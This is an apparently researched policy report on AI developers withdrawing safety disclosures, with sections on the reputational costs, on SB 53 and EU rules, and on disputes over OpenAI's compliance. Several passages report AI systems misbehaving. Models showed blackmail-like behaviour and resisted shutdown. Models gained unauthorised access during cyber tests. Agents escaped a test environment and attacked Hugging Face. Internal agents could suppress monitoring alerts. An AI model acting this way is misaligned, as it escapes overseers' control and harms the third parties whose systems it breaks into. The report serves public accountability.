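Sometimes a withheld report becomes public through a leak. In August 2021 Facebook published what it presented as its first report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States, covering April to June. The New York Times then revealed that Facebook had prepared a report for January to March and shelved it. The most viewed link in the shelved report was a news article about a doctor who had died after a COVID-19 vaccination, which would have embarrassed a company under criticism for spreading doubts about vaccines.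 Facebook released the report the next day and said it had held it back to fix problems. Facebook had never published this kind of report before August, so readers didn't know one was missing until the leak.

The EU's Digital Services Act brought back some of Twitter's reporting. It requires very large platforms to publish regular reports on moderation, and Twitter, by then called X, published its first in autumn 2023. X reported 2,294 moderators working on content in the EU, while TikTok reported 6,125. The figure was unflattering, and X had shown no sign of wanting to publish it. But the law covered only the EU, and it did not restore the worldwide account of government demands. The legal duty also did not guarantee compliance. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because of faults in its public library of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access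 to data.

X published another full global report in September 2024, covering the first half of that year. It had suspended 5.3 million accounts, far more than Twitter had in the first half of 2022, but suspensions for hateful conduct had fallen to about 2,400, from more than 100,000 in the second half of 2021. Readers couldn't easily tell how much of that drop came from weaker enforcement, because X had also narrowed its rules and begun limiting the reach of some posts instead of suspending the people who wrote them. Reports for 2022 and 2023 would at least have shown when the numbers changed. An AI developer that resumes reporting after several models, with different tests and thresholds, would leave a similar break in its record.

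## What withdrawal has cost developers in reputation and business

AI developers that withdrew safety disclosures have drawn plenty of open criticism from politicians and researchers, but there is little evidence that they lost money as a result. A withdrawal could lead politicians to write rules, staff to leave, customers to buy from a rival and investors to pay less for the shares. It is hard to tell whether customers or investors have reacted, because no known survey, procurement rule, usage data or share-price study isolates the effect of a withdrawn disclosure.

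### Politicians

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The activist group PauseAI published the letter. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, the signatories asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it
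- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for all future releases
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates of the tests

The first of these would have ruled out the argument that a preview doesn't count as a release. Google replied that it was already meeting its commitments, but it gave way on one point by confirming that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

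That fact took almost five months to come out. In April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google about government testing for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and Google had not answered. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the first model card did not mention external testing. Google's update of 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them, and neither did the technical reports that followed. Persistent questions therefore led Google to disclose a little more, but not to commit to a fixed timetable.

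The signatories were a small minority of the two Houses, and the letter carried no penalty. In the United States, some political pressure has instead discouraged developers from talking about AI's dangers. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential political figures. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company listed investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts among the possible consequences. Anthropic was writing about its advocacy, not its model reports, but a developer that expects the government to resent talk of danger has a reason to publish less about it.

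### Researchers and staff

Researchers at rival laboratories have been blunter than politicians. About a week after xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Marks works for a competitor, but he complained specifically that outsiders couldn't tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly or whether the results called for more safeguards.

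xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. The model card came out about five weeks later. Criticism may have hastened it, but there is no public evidence either way.

xAI reacted much faster to failures that users could see. Around the time of the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler, and Grok 4 turned out to look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Within days xAI had apologised for the antisemitic remarks, explained the searches and published its changes to the model's instructions. Anyone could reproduce those failures and share them, whereas few users would ever notice a missing biology test.

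In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments". The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with the same overall C+ as in the previous edition, published before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's policy revision of 8 July did not restore the promise, although the company had probably settled that text too early to respond to the index.

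Anthropic has also lost goodwill among former supporters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent figures in AI safety breaking with the company in the months before it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns and joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

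But Coxon objected to the reckless development of advanced AI, and the protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones. Anthropic could have published everything it knew and still faced both complaints. It has also grown to more than 5,000 employees, so the loss of some supporters has not stopped it from hiring. To measure how much dropping the promise hurt Anthropic, researchers would need to know how many people resigned or turned down jobs before and after February 2026, and why, but no such figures are public.

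### Customers

Business customers are well placed to punish a withdrawal because they negotiate contracts and can ask for documents that the public never sees. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) put their share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%, with more than 1,000 of them on contracts worth over $1 million a year.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such customers value openness. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and three of them (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) took the top three places. Their customers may have insisted on openness, or smaller sellers may be using it to compete with bigger ones. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored in the middle. Most of the index also concerns matters other than safety, and a bank that wants to know where a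 model's training data came from may not care how the model did on a virology test.

Sales figures are weak evidence of whether a developer lost business by withdrawing a safety promise. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this growth slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz blamed disappointing models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and problems with how Anthropic retains data from Fable users, and did not list safety disclosure as a cause. This is one commentator's explanation, but with influences this large on sales, a small effect from a withdrawn promise would be very hard to find.

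The clearest case of a customer leaving Anthropic over a safety policy involved a restriction the company kept. In February 2026, the same month it gave up its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

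The dispute also makes any simple comparison of Anthropic's sales before and after February unreliable. Some customers may have left because of the Pentagon, and the refusal may have attracted others. Either effect could easily have been larger than any reaction to the new safety policy.

### Investors and Anthropic's share offering

A listed company's share price can show a reaction within hours. But Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it dropped its promise to pause, and neither did OpenAI when it declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was listed when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a card, but it earns most of its money from advertising, and new US tariffs shook the whole stock market during the three weeks before the card appeared.

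Some professional investors paid little attention to safety disclosure. In its June scorecard, PitchBook rated Anthropic 8.2 out of 10, based on the quality of its revenue, its efficient use of capital, its governance, the durability of its lead and its independence from suppliers of computing power. The scorecard had no category for safety reporting, though governance may overlap with safety.

Others gave reasons why it should matter. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst described failures by AI agents as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. The analyst advised investors to look in Anthropic's filing for information about safety incidents, testing and monitoring. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged them to test whether the authority to pause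 a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target. Neither tried to measure how a weaker promise affects share price.

In November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such offering on record. Nolan puts its market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. Dropping the promise didn't stop investors from buying, but it may still have hurt the company.

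Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had kept its promise. A 1% reduction in the price would have cost the company more than $17 billion in value, but nobody could have separated that from everything else that affected the price. The shares were also volatile, and within nine days the company's value had fallen well below the first-day figure.

Shareholders may even have gained when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The promise could have forced the company to hold back its most profitable products, so investors who took it seriously should have been willing to pay more for shares without it. The share price could then rise while the company's reputation for keeping its word suffered. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would make sense if it expected investors to dislike them.

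Investors also had little influence over safety policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company controls 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Investors could refuse to buy the shares, but they had almost no chance of restoring the old promise by vote.

Anthropic had also kept publishing risk reports, so its offering is weak evidence about how investors would treat a developer that stopped publishing altogether.

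### Little reward for standing out

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. The middle group averaged 36 points out of 100, compared with 78 for the top three companies and 15 for the bottom three. Wan and colleagues explain the five companies' position by arguing that, if customers and investors don't reward openness, large developers can be expected to disclose just enough to avoid embarrassment.

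The history of the index gives this reading some support. Of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. If a high ranking had brought in much business, they would have had a reason to defend it. The questions changed between editions, but they were the same for every company.

The clustering could have other causes. The five companies compete for the same customers, face similar lawsuits and have similar secrets to protect, so they might settle on similar levels of disclosure even if openness brought some reward. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on several of the topics companies are most secretive about, such as training data and computing power. They did not study whether customers would pay more for a model with a better safety report.

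### The cost of candour

Publishing bad news can hurt a developer too, as the coverage of Anthropic's share filing suggests. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called them "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" and singled out blackmailing AI models. Anthropic had written that AI models generally, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, such as attempts to resist being shut down.

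News outlets even reported on the length of the warnings. ABC News ran the headline *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and CBS News ran *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, followed by the question "What could possibly go wrong?" An Axios chart showed about 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. A competitor that kept a similar incident private would have avoided the coverage.

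Anthropic had less freedom to leave material risks out of a prospectus than out of a system card, because companies selling shares have a legal duty to describe them. The headlines didn't prevent a record offering about three weeks later. Mowshowitz thought the same filing understated the danger, so Anthropic got alarming press coverage without satisfying a reader who worries about extinction.

A developer can sometimes make a bad result less embarrassing by testing its rivals' models too. Anthropic tested its own models alongside those of OpenAI, Google and others, and reported that leading models often resorted to blackmail when the researchers left them few other options. Readers could therefore see that the problem wasn't unique to Claude. A developer can't easily do this when the test requires a rival's model without its safeguards.

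Governments may also react to what a developer publishes. According to the Future of Life Institute, the export-control order that shut down Claude Fable 5 came within days of the model's release. No public evidence shows that the system card prompted the order, but other developers could still conclude that publishing a frank account of a model's abilities is risky.

Google and xAI made headlines when they left out whole reports, but a single bad result is much easier to omit without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of reputation by publishing the result and 50 if it were caught hiding it. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the developer loses only 5 units on average by hiding the result. Publishing is better for its reputation only when that chance is above 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could prefer to omit a bad result even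 if the public punished concealment far more harshly than the result itself.

### Whether criticism improved Google's reporting

Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon was far more detailed than the six-page card the parliamentarians complained about. The timing is only weak evidence that their letter contributed to this, because the report came fourteen months after it and Google released the Deep Think update in between without a report of its own.

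New laws are an alternative explanation. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These companies had faced different criticisms, so a shared deadline better explains why they all acted at about the same time. But it doesn't explain everything Google did, because the Deep Think update came about six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect.

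Google may also have had other reasons. Stanciuc mentions a White House framework for AI models before deployment, and if Google had to prepare similar material for officials, publishing some of it would have taken little extra work. Argon was a stronger model with more dangerous abilities to assess, especially in hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing much longer reports by then, which made a short one from Google look worse. Google was also offering Argon to cyber defenders, who had a practical interest in what it could do.

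Criticism could also have worked through the law. When the Gemini 2.5 Pro card was missing in April 2025, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers should write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk". If such complaints helped bring about the new rules, they may have lengthened Google's reports even if they never persuaded Google. Direct influence would be clearer if Google published details that its critics asked for and no law required, such as the name of every outside tester and the dates of the tests.

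## Laws that restrict withdrawal, and how they have been tested

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that releases its most powerful model without a safety report may be violating California law as well as its own commitments. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, made several voluntary practices mandatory. The European Union has a code that calls for similar documents, and a New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three still allow a developer to publish less than it used to. The first public disputes have involved OpenAI, and no court has ruled on any of them.

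### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each model, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

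Computing power is a rough measure of danger. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computation could fall below the law's threshold and legally stop publishing. Outsiders often can't check how much computation a developer used. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

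A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the use of models inside the company. But the law sets no minimum standard for most of these subjects, so a developer can choose a very high capability threshold and still comply.

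The developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". The law does not define "material", and it does not require the developer to mark what changed or keep old versions online. It is unclear whether one general justification would be enough for a rewrite with dozens of changes, which matters because Zhu found that developers' accounts of their changes often omit material ones. Because the 30 days start when the developer makes the change, it could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and explain the change weeks later.

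The rules on model reports are stricter about timing. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to anyone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law has no exception for previews or for customers on expensive plans. If Google released a covered model today as it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no card for three weeks, it would probably break the law. A developer in OpenAI's position with GPT-4.1 could not avoid publishing a report by saying that its model was "not a frontier model", because that would depend on how much computation went into the model.

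Updates are harder to judge because each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. To judge whether Google owed a report for the February 2026 Deep Think update, a reader would have to start with the test in Google's framework.

The report can be short. A large developer has to summarise, in a system card if it likes, the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow the framework. The law does not list any tests, so a developer could remove a test from its framework, publish a justification and then leave the test out of its next card. Some subjects also fall outside the law. OpenAI could have dropped persuasion from its framework without breaching SB 53, because influencing an election isn't one of the law's catastrophic risks.

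Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, which lets an investigator compare it with the public version later. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

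SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban applies to statements, so a developer that leaves out a bad result would probably violate it only if the omission made something else in the document misleading. The separate duty to summarise results might still apply.

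Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Outsiders would have trouble detecting some of these violations. The law therefore protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an internal channel for anonymous reports.

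In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A court can fine a developer for breaking a precise promise but not for declining to make one, which may help explain why Anthropic wrote a separate, less demanding compliance framework.

### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Signing the EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary, gives them a recognised way to show that they do. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

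Signatories must disclose more to the regulator than to the public. They must give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. The AI Office also receives a detailed report on each covered model.

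Signatories have to publish only a summary of these documents, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller document for EU purposes. A developer could therefore shorten its public summary without changing the AI Office's copy, and readers wouldn't know what the longer document contained.

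Under its framework, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the existing reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't consider one necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. These exceptions are sensible ways to avoid pointless paperwork, but the first and third depend largely on OpenAI's own assessment.

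When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was then considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Like SB 53, the amended act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and leaves them to write most of the rules they must follow. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

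The table applies the California and EU rules to the main forms of withdrawal, assuming that the law covers the model and the developer.

| Withdrawal | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing model report | Not allowed once the developer deploys the model | The AI Office must receive a report; the public may get only a summary |
| Thinner report | Allowed if it still summarises the assessments and results | The public summary can shrink while the regulator's report stays detailed |
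| Redaction | Allowed for listed reasons, normally with a description | Allowed in public summaries |
| Weaker commitment | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days | Allowed if the framework still meets the code |
| Unannounced edit | Not allowed for a material change after 30 days | The AI Office must receive the update and a changelog |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

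The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. The Midas Project argued that this was illegal, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It maintained that the "ambiguous" rule applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding.

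The Midas Project questioned the proxy tests, pointing out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

A court would have to decide which reading of OpenAI's rule applies, with little guidance from the law. SB 53 protects statements made in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI might have violated the law even if it misread its own rule honestly. But a judge may hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule that reasonable people read in two ways, and OpenAI wrote this one before anyone could be fined for breaking it.

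OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending the framework to say what the company meant, then publishing the new text with a reason for the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

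The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is known.

### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the new document applied "relevant parts of that approach" to specific legal obligations. The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For three of them, it describes three tiers of increasing model ability. At the third tier for loss of control, for example, a model could work autonomously for long periods and hide well enough that monitoring couldn't rule out an escape from human control.

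In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It said it publishes its findings in system cards and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation.

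OpenAI states in the newer document that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's SB 53. The law therefore requires OpenAI to follow that document, whichever framework the company regards as more important.

But the document's wording gives OpenAI a better defence than the accusation suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it never explicitly promises to publish a tier for each model. It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

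The Midas Project's best argument combines the framework with the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results of its risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed Astra against the tiers, Astra's tier looks like one of the most important results. If OpenAI did not use the tiers, it would have to explain why they were inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row. OpenAI could reply that the law requires summaries and leaves the format to the developer.

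Readers lost little information about cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under its older Preparedness Framework. It reserves that rating, the highest, for models that can carry out advanced attacks on their own, and the third cyber tier in the newer framework describes much the same ability. The gap matters more for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category.

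OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did contain related evidence in a section on alignment, which OpenAI revised on 9 September to explain its tests more fully. The company added a warning that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and it dated and described the changes. But it did not give readers its overall judgement of how close Astra was to the levels it had defined three months earlier.

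OpenAI had never published these tiers for a model, so their absence from Astra's card isn't a simple case of withdrawal. The baseline for judging the card is OpenAI's own framework, which may be too loosely worded to show that the company broke it.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The case concerns what OpenAI told the public about how safely it tests its models, which is a different kind of disclosure.

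In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that there were about 700 agents and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents got into five customer datasets.

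SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but California said this attack didn't reach the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Even if the law had applied, the report would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

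The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older and broader laws than SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that statute could still matter because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 also leaves the state's existing legal remedies intact.

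In the complaint, Bonta treats OpenAI's safety assurances much like false advertising in a consumer case. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to keep them from causing damage outside. He calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

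If a court accepts this theory, a developer could be liable for a reassuring sentence in a blog post or system card, even where SB 53 doesn't require the document. That would give developers a reason to make their claims more accurate, but also to make fewer of them. A lawyer could easily recommend deleting the sentence instead of improving the safeguard.

Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures to support the state's case, even though the state is suing partly because it wants more openness. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cited a later OpenAI study, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

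The complaint's other main charge is that OpenAI withheld information. Bonta alleges that the company admitted to his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses the company of refusing to give details about all the incidents it knew of.

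If the two counts use the same definition, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents at most. But the definitions may differ. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and an agent that broke into another company could both count as a loss of control, and OpenAI may have published only the serious incidents. Readers can't tell without descriptions of the rest. A developer has more freedom to withhold minor incidents from the public than from an investigator with a subpoena, so the alleged refusal is the more serious charge.

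OpenAI has responded in the press but is not known to have replied formally in court. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. In a fuller statement, quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for disclosing misalignment and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. The company did not explain the difference between 80 incidents and 27 in that statement. Two days after the suit, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes a section on incident response and disclosure.

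No court has made findings on these allegations. OpenAI may be able to show that its statements were accurate when it made them, that they were too general to mislead anyone, or that it gave investigators more than the complaint suggests.

### The size of the penalties

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about 13 minutes. The maximum fines for three violations would equal about 40 minutes of revenue. A company that expected to lose one large customer by publishing a result would lose less by withholding it and paying the fine.

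Bonta is asking for even less per violation in his November suit, $2,500 from each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 together. But it could count misleading statements instead, and there may be thousands of those. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, California's courts counted misleading communications separately, and the company's penalty was about $302 million after an appeal.

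Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and repay money it obtained improperly. He is asking for court orders to stop the practices, which could matter more than the payments. SB 53's enforcement section mentions only civil penalties, which may be one reason he relied on other laws.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines than California's law. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the limit would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission gained this power in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use it.

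Even a small fine can have an effect, because a finding that a developer had misled the public about catastrophic risk would help private plaintiffs and embarrass the developer in negotiations with business customers. But the attorney general would first have to bring a case, and the Midas Project's two accusations have so far led to no known action under SB 53.

### Proposals to extend or override the duties

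In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI became the first major AI company to call for changes to California's SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

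That definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but because it is based on harm to a third party, it would leave out the incidents in the complaint where agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, which might cover those incidents. Such rules would do little about a developer that shortens its system cards or weakens its framework.

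Congress could also remove much of what California has done, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2025, members of Congress considered putting an override into the annual defence bill. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and Congress passed the bill without the provision. The Federal Communications Commission had meanwhile opened an inquiry into using its own powers against state AI laws. Bonta and other attorneys general opposed the inquiry in a letter that December, described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

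The same month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

If an override succeeded, developers could legally stop publishing the California documents. Developers that sell in Europe would still have duties there, but much of what they send to the AI Office is confidential. American readers would again depend mainly on voluntary reports.

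Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the main proposals now before Congress, which are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Next Web reported in October that a bill Anthropic circulated privately would have overridden some of those laws, although the company said it would rewrite that part. None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

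## Designs for making disclosure hard to reverse

SB 53 lets a developer publish less than it used to, provided it explains the change. Some proposals would go further and make disclosure easier to extend than to cut back. Such an arrangement is a ratchet, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. A complete one has four parts:

- a recorded baseline, so that everyone can see what the developer published before
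- a barrier to going below it
- someone who notices if the developer does
- a consequence

AI developers already supply some of these parts. Anthropic, for instance, keeps every past version of its voluntary policy online. These versions provide a baseline, but nothing outside the company stops it from promising less in the next one. Gallagher lists the lack of a barrier to weakening commitments as one of three gaps in current laws.

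### Trade agreements and the Paris Agreement

Trade negotiators distinguish between standstill and ratchet clauses. Under a standstill clause, a country promises to keep a market at least as open as it was when it signed. Under a ratchet clause, it also promises not to reverse any later opening. A European Commission fact sheet, *Services and investment in EU trade deals* (2016), gives the example of a country that promises to let foreigners own 30% of a domestic company and later voluntarily raises the limit to 40%. A standstill clause would let the country return to 30% but go no lower, while a ratchet clause would make 40% the new minimum.

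For model reports, a standstill would require a developer to keep publishing the tests it was publishing when the rule began. A ratchet would extend that requirement to every test it published afterwards.

The trade version has all four parts. The treaty records the baseline and forbids going below it, foreign companies notice when they lose access, and their governments can start a dispute. AI disclosure has no equivalent of the foreign companies, because readers don't lose money when a developer stops publishing a test score.

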